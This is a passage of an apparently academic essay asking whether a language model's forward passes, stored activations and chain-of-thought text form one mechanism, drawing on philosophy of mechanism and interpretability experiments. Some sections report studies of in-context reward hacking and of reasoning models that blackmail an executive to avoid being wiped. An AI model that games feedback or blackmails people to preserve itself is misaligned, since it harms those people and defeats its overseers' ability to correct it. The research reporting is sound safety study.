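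The agent's neurons turn sensory input into movement, and the movement changes the agent's position relative to the object, which changes the next input. Beer analysed these two halves separately and then showed how they combine to produce the scanning. Zednik argues that this is a mechanistic explanation with two working parts. The phenomenon being explained determines what belongs to the mechanism, so the neurons are enough to explain how the agent converts input into movement, but explaining the scanning requires the environment too. Beer also explained the agent's half by the contributions of individual neurons, so one mechanism sits inside the other, as a forward pass could sit inside a generation loop.

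The example also weakens the complaint about passivity. Beer's environment consists of two equations, one that moves the agent sideways according to the output of its motor neurons and another that lowers the object at a constant speed. This is hardly more elaborate than appending a token, yet the agent's scanning depends on it. But unlike a text, which changes only when somebody adds to it, the object keeps falling whatever the agent does.

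Generation is in one respect easier to analyse than Beer's agent. The agent and its environment affect each other continuously, and some philosophers think this makes it impossible to say what each contributes. Beer dealt with this by asking how fast the agent would end up moving if its input stayed constant. In ordinary generation, the text does stay constant during a forward pass, so the network and the text affect each other alternately.

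According to Zednik, Bechtel holds that the mechanisms of mental phenomena lie in the mind or brain, and that the environment supplies only the conditions they need. Zednik replies that research on tasks such as long division at a chalkboard suggests otherwise. Meyer (2020), in *The Non-mechanistic Option*, argues that a mathematical account of how a system changes over time can explain its behaviour without describing a mechanism. If Meyer is right, a good theory of the generation loop might leave open how many mechanisms the loop contains. For the multiplication, Zednik's approach seems more useful, because we can say what the network and the text each contribute. Experiments that change the text could test whether it is a working part.

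### Feedback loops during use

Tools, users and other models can also steer a loop. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and Wang (2025) had a model attempt the same task repeatedly and gave each response a numerical score. Each new prompt contained all the earlier responses and their scores. The responses improved as this record grew, on tasks including competition mathematics, creative writing and the number puzzle Game of 24. The model's weights didn't change, so the improvement came from what the loop put into the context.

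The method still helped when the model scored its own responses. This confirms part of what Xu and colleagues claim, since a model can supply its own feedback as well as its own actions. It also shows that a loop can be useful without anything from outside the model.

A loop can also push a model towards a badly specified goal. Pan and colleagues (2024) called this in-context reward hacking and traced it to feedback loops. For example, an agent that tries to attract attention on social media might reread its earlier posts and make the next ones more provocative. Each change could look small, and the drift would be visible only over many rounds. Reward hacking more often refers to training, where a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward, but here the weights stay fixed and the changing context alters the model's behaviour.

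Later research has found the same problem in other settings. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which one model repeatedly revised its work in response to another model's evaluation. The score could keep rising while the true quality of the work fell. *COBALT* (2026) examines models that write computer programs and receive test results, some of which are wrong. The models can't alter the tests, so they have to keep a correct program despite mistaken feedback. Even recent models often failed at this, and training on examples with faulty tests solved only part of the problem. To explain why such a model abandoned a correct program, we have to mention the faulty test.

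Feedback can also reduce the problem. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models working on creative writing and coding tasks initially exploited flaws in their instructions 50–70% of the time. By criticising their responses and then rewriting the instructions, they typically reduced these flaws by more than 90%. The loop helped here because the model could change the goal as well as its attempts to meet it.

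With several agents, the loop may run through many separate episodes. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of agents that had communicated and worked together, behaviour that no single episode explains. Even Bechtel makes an exception for social phenomena, accepting that the responsible system can include several agents and their environment.

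## What passes from one token to the next: text or stored activations

It is fairly clear what agents pass to one another when they exchange messages, but less clear what carries over from one forward pass of a model to the next. Levy and colleagues hold that only text does. If they are right, the fourteen passes of the multiplication look like separate runs connected by a written record. But in ordinary decoding, the thirteenth pass also reads keys and values that the software stored during earlier passes. If those activations make a difference of their own, the passes look more like parts of one process.

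### Narrow and wide connections

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic account of how to divide a complex system into parts. It calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. One example is a building whose rooms contain cubicles with thin partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to match one another. We can therefore ignore the rest of the building when studying one room over an hour, but over a week we also need the other rooms' average temperatures, though nothing more detailed.

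John Haugeland used a similar idea in his essay *Mind Embodied and Embedded* to ask where a mind ends. He argued that the boundary between two components belongs at an interface, a place where their interactions are well defined, reliable and relatively simple. The socket between a lamp and the mains is one example. Haugeland doubted that the brain and body have such an interface, because so many nerve fibres connect them and the signals depend so much on the particular body.

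A token looks like an ideal interface, since it is a single item from a fixed list. The cache is a much wider connection.

### Seventeen bits and 1.2 million

Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient case for comparing the two. Its vocabulary has 151,936 entries, so it takes at most log₂ 151,936 ≈ 17.2 bits to specify a token. Each of its 36 layers stores eight keys and eight values for every position. A key or value consists of 128 numbers, which usually take 16 bits each. The cache for one position therefore takes up

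$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 16 = 1{,}179{,}648 \text{ bits},$$

or about 69,000 times as much as the token. If Qwen3-8B did our multiplication, the thirteenth pass would have access to about 17.7 million bits from earlier positions, while the sixteen tokens of text would fit into about 275.

By these figures, the passes are far from nearly decomposable. But the size of a store is only an upper limit on the information it holds, and both limits here are well above the actual amounts.

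A token conveys little if the model could have predicted it. The standard measure of uncertainty about the next token is entropy, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is one bit for a fair coin and close to zero if one outcome is nearly certain. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured it for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model further trained to act as an assistant. The median was 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) per token while the model wrote its own replies, and 1.74 nats (about 2.5 bits) on ordinary web text. At most points in its own replies, the choice of token added almost nothing to what the model could infer from the text so far.

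The cache is limited in a different way, because its contents depend only on the text. At the first position there are at most 151,936 possible sets of keys and values, one for each possible first token, so the 1.2 million bits stored there can't carry more than 17.2 bits of information. At position $n$ the maximum is $17.2n$ bits. A text would need about 69,000 tokens to contain enough information to fill the cache at a single position.

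The cache gives later passes the results of earlier computation. The text "347 × 80 =" determines the product, but the model still has to calculate it. If the activations at an earlier position already contain a result, later positions can use it instead of recomputing it.

### When the text screens off the cache

Let $x_{\le t}$ be the text so far and $C_t$ the stored keys and values. If nobody interferes, the text fixes the cache, and therefore

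$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t},\, C_t) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}).$$

The text screens off the cache, meaning that once we know the text, also knowing the cache doesn't help us predict the next token. This formalizes Levy and colleagues' claim that the model could recompute everything in the cache.

The equation is correct, but it is weaker evidence for separate runs than it seems. A cached pass takes in only the newest token and the stored keys and values, so given those, the earlier text is redundant too. Similarly, if a heating system displays the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, each reading makes the other redundant, but that doesn't show which one controls the boiler. To find out, we have to change one and leave the other alone.

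For a language model, this means keeping the text and replacing the cache with a different one, $C'$. The next-token probabilities are then

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t},\, \mathrm{do}(C_t = C')),$$

where "do" marks a value that an experimenter has set. In general they differ from the original probabilities, because the network computes with whatever keys and values it receives. So the text screens off the cache only in undisturbed operation.

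A defender of separate runs can object that this proves very little. Changing a few digits in a calculator's memory halfway through a sum would also change the answer, and we would say that we had broken the calculator. The objection is fair as a point about information, but a mechanism is a causal organisation, and a calculator's memory is part of the mechanism by which it adds.

Each position depends on the activations of earlier positions, whether or not those activations were computed in an earlier pass. If the software recomputes everything at each step, this dependence is within a single pass. In ordinary decoding, each new position gets its own pass, so experiments on stored activations bear on how passes are connected.

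Recomputation isn't exact in practice. Models usually calculate with 16-bit numbers, and because each sum is rounded, the order of additions can affect the result. In the common FP16 format, whole numbers just above 2,048 go up in steps of two, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048. If we add the two ones first, we get 2,050. Software that uses a cache adds numbers in a different order from software that doesn't, so their results can differ.

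In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared the two on school mathematics problems with three small models and reported that the texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs. This figure should be treated with caution, because in a separate comparison in the same paper only about 1% of tokens changed overall, and fewer than 2% on any model. The average gap between the two distributions was also about a hundredth as large as in the first comparison.

 

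With 32-bit numbers, the differences in the text disappeared altogether, so they are caused by rounding rather than by caching itself. A 16-bit cache does contain something the text lacks, a trace of the order in which the software did its sums. If 27,760 and 27,670 were almost equally probable, that trace could determine which one the model writes. But nothing suggests that models use it to carry information forward, so it gives little support to the idea that generation is a single process.

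### Computing early for later tokens

If each pass is a complete run that produces one distribution, we might expect all its work to serve that distribution. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They distinguish two reasons why activations at one position might help at a later one. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it may be useful later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

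In the multiplication, a semicolon follows 27,760. The model is pre-caching if, at the position of 27,760, it computes something about that number that doesn't help it predict the semicolon but that it later uses to compute the sum.

Pre-caching can arise because ordinary training rewards it. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. Training adjusts the weights according to

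$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j,$$

which includes the effect of computation at position $i$ on errors at later positions. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the terms in which $j$ is greater than $i$. These models can still read earlier activations, but training never rewards them for preparing anything.

The first experiment used a task designed to make preparation useful. At each position, a small model receives a random number and the result of a biased coin toss. Usually it only has to repeat the number, but if the coin comes up heads, it has to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. With heads 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, while always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary model had learned to compute the function for each number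 as it arrived. It did so even when heads came up only 1% of the time, so that about nine in ten of these results would never be needed.

On real text the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could see only the current token had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier context. Most of the information that later positions use in GPT-2 therefore seems to be breadcrumbs. In the Pythia family, pre-caching became more important as models grew from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Many current models are far larger, and these experiments don't show how much pre-caching they do.

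The result for GPT-2 fits the view that passes are separate runs, since each pass does roughly what it would do if only its own prediction mattered. Pre-caching fits that view less well, because a pass that prepares material for a later one is acting as a stage in an extended mechanism. The comparison with the 5.33 model doesn't separate the effect of text from that of stored activations, because that model had lost access to both the earlier words and everything computed from them.

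### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues studied, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude 3.5 Haiku had written any of the second line. This alone doesn't show that later passes use a plan stored in the cache. The pass that produces the last word also has access to "grab it" in the first line, so it could compute a rhyme without the stored plan.

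To see which happened, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at one position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the line break, not at other positions, even those closer to the end of the line. So the last word depended on activity at that earlier position, and the model did not simply choose a rhyme when it needed one.

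The plan also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", since a comparison is a natural way to bring in a rabbit. So when the model rewrote the whole line under the intervention, the intervention could affect the last word through the new words as well as through the cache. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed the others or because the model sometimes improvises.

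Other models show less planning than this example might suggest. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line boundary, and it did so more accurately in larger models. To test whether the models used this information, they used activation patching, copying activations from one text into the processing of another. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. By contrast, *What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models, as well as the answer to a question.

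These findings may be compatible, because steering can add a strong signal that a model responds to even if it normally works without one. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* fits this reading. It counts something as planning only if a representation of a future word helps cause both that word and the text leading up to it, as when "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a". By that standard, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering brought out some further planning, which increased with model size.

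Rhyming is unusual because the end of the line constrains everything before it, so one couplet doesn't show that every episode follows a stored plan. For the multiplication, we would therefore need to check whether the model has selected the second product by the time it writes 80.

### A concept inserted before the word

A model might also use earlier activations to judge what it has already written. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this using prefilling, in which someone else writes part of the model's reply.

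Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically called it an accident. When he repeated the conversation but added a pattern of activity representing "bread" at positions before the reply, the models became less likely to disown the word and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

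The experiment used 50 random sentence-word pairs, and the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. When Lindsey added the pattern during the later question instead, it had no similar effect. He also checked that the models could still copy the original sentence, so the pattern had not overwritten what they read.

The written conversation was the same with and without the pattern, so the text can't explain why the answer changed. The models must have used activations from before the word, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only text matters from one token to the next. But the experiment doesn't show that a model keeps a record of its choices. A simpler possibility is that some part of the network compares a word with what the earlier activations made likely, and the inserted pattern made "bread" likely. Also, no ordinary text would have produced those activations, so Levy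 and colleagues could still be right about undisturbed generation.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) isolated the cache more strictly. They fixed the first exchange of a conversation in advance, inserted a concept only while the software built the cache for that exchange, and stopped inserting it before asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B whether anyone had inserted one. Without an explanatory document in the prompt, the insertion raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, it raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

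They also asked the model which of nine concepts they had inserted, and read its answer from a layer near the end of the network. With the best prompt, this answer carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The visible text carried none, because it was identical whichever concept they chose. The experiment therefore directly measured information passing through the cache and not through the text, although the experimenters had inserted that information themselves.

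The model nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Inserting a concept also shifted its answers to some factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may be general confusion. However, random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

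Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, give a more deflationary account of a related test, in which Lindsey asked models directly whether they noticed an inserted thought. They found that large open models could often tell that something was wrong without being able to say what, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Choosing a concept from a list of nine is easier than naming one freely, which may explain why Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got better results. In Lindsey's version, the inserted pattern also stayed in place while the model answered, so that test provides less evidence about what passes from earlier positions to later ones.

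*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found that models detected inserted concepts moderately often, with no false alarms. The ability was strongest when models answered as the assistant they were shaped into by later training, so it is probably not a feature of autoregressive generation in general.

G. and Lindsey looked for similar effects without inserting anything. They report that assistant models settle on a topic before the first word of a reply, and become less certain of their next words if someone prefills a reply on a different topic. Each of five models was also more confident when reading its own replies than when reading the others'. Both findings are consistent with a model comparing incoming tokens with its earlier predictions. But unlike the insertion experiments, these comparisons use different text in each condition, so they can't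 separate the effect of the text from that of the cache.

When asked outright whether a reply was their own, models could answer correctly, but through a separate process that ran only just before the answer. So they seem to work out the answer when asked, rather than carry it from token to token. We would expect this if passes were separate runs, though models may still draw on stored activations when they do it.

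### Feeding hidden states back

The last layer's output never enters the cache, so it can return to the first layer only as a token. The cache is large, but each token carries at most about 17 bits.

Some models avoid this bottleneck. In Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model uses its last hidden state directly as the next input during part of its reasoning, without converting it to a token. In a model the size of Qwen3-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. That is about 3,800 times the capacity of a token, and no sampler picks one option and discards the rest.

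Zhang and colleagues describe the information lost when a token holds less than the hidden state that produced it. An ordinary model has to make up for this loss by writing out intermediate results. A model that feeds back its hidden state largely avoids the loss, so it doesn't have to write them out.

Hidden-state feedback removes the interface that made a token look like a boundary, so there is no obvious place to cut the process between one step and the next. We also can no longer rebuild the intermediate states from the visible text in a single pass, and would have to run the steps again in order.

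Yet if nothing in the process is random, the prompt still determines all those states, so they add no information to it, just as the cache adds no information to the text in ordinary generation. Likewise, when a recurrent network reads a sentence, the words so far determine its hidden state. People don't usually conclude from this that each step of the network is a separate run, so the cache's adding no information can't by itself show that each forward pass is a separate run. Ordinary generation differs in that the model can easily rebuild its earlier activations, using only the text and one forward pass.

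## Whether the generated text is a working part of the mechanism

A model could write 27,760 and then not use it. The thirteenth pass has access to the prompt as well as the working, so it could in principle calculate 347 × 86 from the prompt alone. The two products would then be like a refrigerator's hum, which accompanies the cooling without contributing to it. Philosophers have a test for distinguishing the parts of a mechanism from things that merely accompany it, and recent experiments on chains of thought come close to applying it.

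### Mutual manipulability

Carl Craver proposed the test in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), a book about explanation in neuroscience. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) restates it as three conditions. Something is a component if it is part of the whole, some change to it changes what the whole does, and some change to what the whole does changes it.

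Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when someone taps it on the head. Disabling a certain touch-sensitive neuron stops the worm from reversing, and recordings show that the neuron fires when a tap makes the worm reverse. The neuron therefore belongs to the mechanism. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) discuss a contrasting case from Craver's book. Blood flow in the brain changes when a person performs a mental task, but Craver excludes it from the mechanism because it fails the other half of the test, which requires that intervening on the part change the behavior. A chain of thought might likewise change with the task without being part of the mechanism that performs it.

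In 2012, the philosopher David Kaplan proposed using mutual manipulability to find the limits of cognition. On his proposal, experiments could help decide whether something like Otto's notebook is part of a cognitive process or only an outside influence on it.

Critics soon found a flaw in the test. An experimenter can't change what a whole mechanism does without changing its parts, because the whole's activity consists of theirs. According to Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, the charge is that the test is inconsistent, because its idea of an intervention comes from a theory of causation, but the relation between a mechanism and its parts isn't meant to be causal.

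Craver and colleagues respond by describing the phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output. Being a component then means lying causally between the two, which is close to what Harinen (2014) called "causal inbetweenness" in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*. Their revised test combines three experiments. Blocking the component while supplying the input should change or prevent the output, stimulating the component should produce the output, and supplying the input should activate the component when the output occurs.

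They add that the component must do the same kind of thing, within an overlapping range, in all three. For example, brushing a worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and an experimenter can make the neuron fire so fast that it dies. But the neuron's firing is not on a causal path from brushing to death, because brushing never makes it fire that fast.

Baumgartner and Casini object that the revision turns the relation between a mechanism and its parts into ordinary causation. This matters little here, since the question is whether the text lies on the causal path from prompt to answer. They also object that the revised test can identify components but can't rule anything out, which matters more. If an experiment on 27,760 finds no effect, we can't conclude that the written product is outside the mechanism.

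### Changing 27,760

For the multiplication, the input is the prompt and the output is the final number. To test the first product, we replace 27,760 with 27,670 and let the model continue. If it uses the written product, it should answer 29,752. If it still answers 29,842, it may have ignored the changed number or corrected it. We can also blank out the 86 in the prompt, give the model the two finished lines, and see whether it still reaches 29,842.

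Then we change the task and see whether the step changes. If the prompt is 347 × 96, the first product should become 31,230. If it is 347 × 87, the first product should stay the same and only the second should change. The test requires only that at least one change to the task alters the step.

The matching requirement rules out cruder edits. Replacing 27,760 with the word "potato" would probably change the answer, but it would show only that nonsense disrupts the model. A slightly wrong product is closer to something the model might write by itself.

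The test would miss some components. Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals. The bicycle won't go without it, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling doesn't change it. Similarly, a language model's weights stay the same whatever the prompt is, yet nobody would leave them out of the mechanism.

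### Resampling from every sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran a large version of the first experiment. They studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. They picked ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

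An older method of finding the important sentences is to interrupt the model after each one and demand an answer. By this measure, calculations mattered most. But interrupting the model hides the effect of a sentence that starts a line of work, because the work hasn't happened yet. Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model continue to the end, 100 times from each point. If $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ the sentence that replaces it when the model resamples, and $A_{S_i}$ and $A'_{S_i}$ the final answers with and without the original, then

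$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\, p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i}) \,\right].$$

The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements whose meaning differs from the original, according to a program that compares sentences. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are the same. If 90% of continuations reach the right answer with the sentence and 60% without it, and the rest all reach the same wrong answer, the importance is about 0.31.

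This method ranked plans and expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", above calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, which wrongly counts a leading zero. At sentence 13, it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. When the researchers demanded an immediate answer at that point, the model got it wrong.

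Calculations may affect the answer despite their low ranking. Once our model has written "347 × 80 =", it will nearly always write 27,760, so resampling would seldom produce anything else. The comparison program might also treat a wrong answer such as 27,670 as having much the same meaning. The product could therefore have an importance close to zero even if the final sum depends on it completely. Resampling finds where the outcome is still open, while mutual manipulability concerns everything the outcome depends on, including steps that the model was bound to take.

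Bogdan and colleagues also used two methods that examine the inside of the network. With the first, they found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, again mostly plans, doubts and checks. With the second, they stopped all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling for 19 of the 20 solutions, but only weakly, with an average of 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They acknowledge that blocking attention also puts the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

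### Sentences that come back

Resampling replaces a sentence only once, so the model can restate the original a few lines later. Macar and colleagues tried to measure and correct for this in *Thought Branches*, which followed in October 2025.

The researchers used a scenario in which a model manages email for a company that plans to wipe the model at five o'clock. The emails reveal that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. They generated 100 continuations from every sentence in those chains, and another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

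The resilience of a sentence is the number of times its content survives resampling. The software resamples from the sentence onwards and looks for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, the software resamples again from there, and it stops once the content no longer appears. A second measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, compares outcomes with the original sentence against outcomes in continuations where nothing like it ever appears:

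$$\mathrm{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\, p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i : T_j \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i}) \,\right].$$

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes. Plans to blackmail had a much larger effect. With the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*, all the categories looked about equally important.

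The new measure also has a weakness, because it selects continuations by what they go on to contain. A text that never mentions a plan to blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, whatever effect the original planning sentence had. This makes the large effect of plans less impressive. The selection doesn't undermine the result for self-preservation, since it would tend to exaggerate an effect and the researchers found almost none.

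But that result is about sentences in the chain of thought, not the model's motives. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, so the idea of survival remains in the input even when it disappears from the chain of thought. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim it settles whether models act to preserve themselves.

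### Kidneys and livers

Resilience measures a model's tendency to restore a step that has been removed. This tendency is a general problem for the mutual manipulability test, which assumes that an experimenter can change one part and see what difference it makes. If the model restores the step elsewhere, the experiment compares two texts that both contain it, only in different places. The answer stays the same, and we might wrongly conclude that the step did nothing.

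Biologists have long dealt with the same problem. Craver and colleagues point out that either of a person's two kidneys can keep the concentration of the blood in balance. If a surgeon removes one, the other takes over, and a blood test shows no change unless the body is under strain. Yet the removed kidney had been part of the mechanism. Similarly, if we delete the line that contains 27,760 from the multiplication, the model may use the prompt to work out the product again inside the network, without writing it down.

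A model that rewrites the deleted line is more like a liver, which grows back after a surgeon removes part of it. To show the text's role when the model has a backup, like a second kidney, we have to disable both the text and the backup or make the problem harder, for example by using numbers too large for the model to multiply without written working. When the model rewrites the line, we have to keep deleting it, as the resilience procedure does.

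Neither remedy isolates a single part, which was the purpose of the original test. When the first product stays out of the text, the model may have switched to 300 × 86 and 47 × 86, in which case any difference in the answer is a difference between two methods. Bogdan and colleagues concede a related gap in their work, which doesn't fully handle cases where several routes or several sufficient causes lead to the same sentence.

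Restoration also suggests that different strings of tokens can serve as the same component. If, even with nothing deleted, the model can write the first product in either of two places, or as "27,760" or "twenty-seven thousand seven hundred and sixty", then the answer depends on the product being available before the sum. This fits the view that an episode is one run with stages, where different text can fill the same stage. It doesn't prove that view, because each forward pass could restore a missing step simply by responding to text that lacks it.

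### Handwritten and resampled edits

Many earlier experiments changed a chain of thought by inserting a sentence that a researcher had written. Macar and colleagues compared this with sampling many possible next sentences from the model and keeping those with the meaning they wanted, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They call these edits on-policy because the model could plausibly have produced them at that point.

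In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, inserting sentences that were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in another context changed the final outcome very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the difference to error correction, in which the model treats an inserted sentence as irrelevant or as not its own.

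The immediate effects differed much less. Another analysis looked at the 128 characters on either side of each insertion and asked whether the model had changed its plan or carried on as if nothing had happened:

| Task | Plan changed, handwritten | Plan changed, resampled | No effect, handwritten | No effect, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 64.7% | 67.4% | 24.5% | 11.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 78.5% | 87.4% | 14.0% | 7.1% |
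| Mathematics | 64.7% | 55.1% | 9.2% | 32.3% |

In the first two tasks, models often responded to a handwritten sentence but later went back to what they had been doing. An experimenter who looked only at the next line would therefore overestimate the effect of the edit, and looking only at the outcome might suggest that the model had never responded to it.

In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan more often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. If so, inserting 27,670 into the multiplication is a fairer experiment than inserting a moral objection into a blackmail scenario.

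These results show why the matching requirement matters in practice. A handwritten "But wait, is this really the right approach?" has different effects from a doubt the model produces itself, even though the two may belong to the same category. The resampled doubts may have worked better partly because they referred to the plan at hand. One of them, "However, that's speculative", was about an idea the model had just raised. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the model having written the doubts and how much comes from their better fit with the surrounding text.

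### Copying activations from written working

Text might matter only through what the network computes while writing it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tried to transfer that computation to a run in which the model did not write out its steps. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 simple word problems with two versions of the prompt. One version contained a worked example, which led the model to write out its steps, and the other contained an example that went straight to the answer. Both examples used the phrase "The answer is", so the researchers could align the two runs just before the number.

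They recorded the output of every attention head at every token of the written working. They then copied these outputs, one at a time, into the direct-answer run just after "The answer is". Single heads made no meaningful difference. So they grouped the tokens by part of speech, chose the three most influential heads for each group, and copied all the chosen outputs in together. One of their measures was

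$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{M_{\text{patch}} - M_{\text{NoCoT}}}{M_{\text{CoT}} - M_{\text{NoCoT}}},$$

where $M$ is the margin by which the correct token's score exceeds that of its strongest rival. If the margin is −1 without working, 3 with it and 1 after copying, the MRR is 0.5, so copying has recovered half the difference.

Copying the activations moved the model's predictions substantially towards those it makes after written steps. Activations from a different problem helped less, and random ones didn't help. With written steps, the model had solved 21 of the 32 problems. When the researchers switched off the chosen heads while it worked through them, it solved none, compared with 12 when they switched off heads at random. But switching off another control set, chosen by its response to random activations, reduced the score to four. With only 32 problems, the gap between none and four is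 weak evidence that the method finds heads specific to reasoning. Without the chosen heads, the model also mixed up the example with the question and lost the phrase that introduces the answer.

The copied activations worked in a run whose text contained no written steps, so the steps didn't have to be present at that point. But the activations came from a run in which the model had written those steps and used them as input, and later activations could already reflect earlier results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the text had no effect when the model produced it. The experiment is also less sequential than its name suggests, because all the copied activations go into a single position, and the researchers measured only the first token of the answer.

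Extra tokens may also help regardless of what they contain, since each one gives the network another position at which to compute. Dura and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which a sequence of tokens provided room for hidden calculation. The format of the text may matter too. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models solved more school mathematics problems when their answers followed the expected template more closely, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.92. They conclude that this structure matters more than the correctness of individual steps, but the correlation measures only structure, so it can't show which matters more.

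Changing 27,760 to 27,670 avoids both complications. The template and the number of tokens stay the same, at least if each number counts as one token. If the answer changes by 90, the model must have used the number.

### Causal role and truthful description

A text can affect a computation and still describe it badly. The Catalan function that added ten to every number it wrote would fail without its record, although every entry in it is wrong. An accurate sentence can also have hardly any effect. In another of Macar and colleagues' experiments, 99% of the chains of thought that included "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no", but the sentence made almost no difference because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

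Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is truthful, or "faithful", by adding a hint to a question. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They ran both versions of each question 100 times and found 40 questions where the remark made the model choose that answer more often, by at least ten percentage points. For each, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

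They then placed the first sentence of the chain after the same question without the hint and had the model generate 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The hinted answer became more common as they transplanted more of the text, usually gradually rather than in one jump.

This is good evidence that the text helps cause the answer. In the second run, the model computed its activations from only the question and the transplanted sentences, without the hint, so any influence of the hint had to come through those sentences. The gradual rise is weaker evidence by itself, because keeping more of any chain of thought tends to make its final answer more likely. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison.

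Macar and colleagues describe the result as "nudged reasoning". The hint influences which facts the model brings up and whether it reconsiders, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. They contrast this with a model that decides on an answer first and makes up reasons later. They also cite as support that, more than 80% of the time, such hints don't change the answer.

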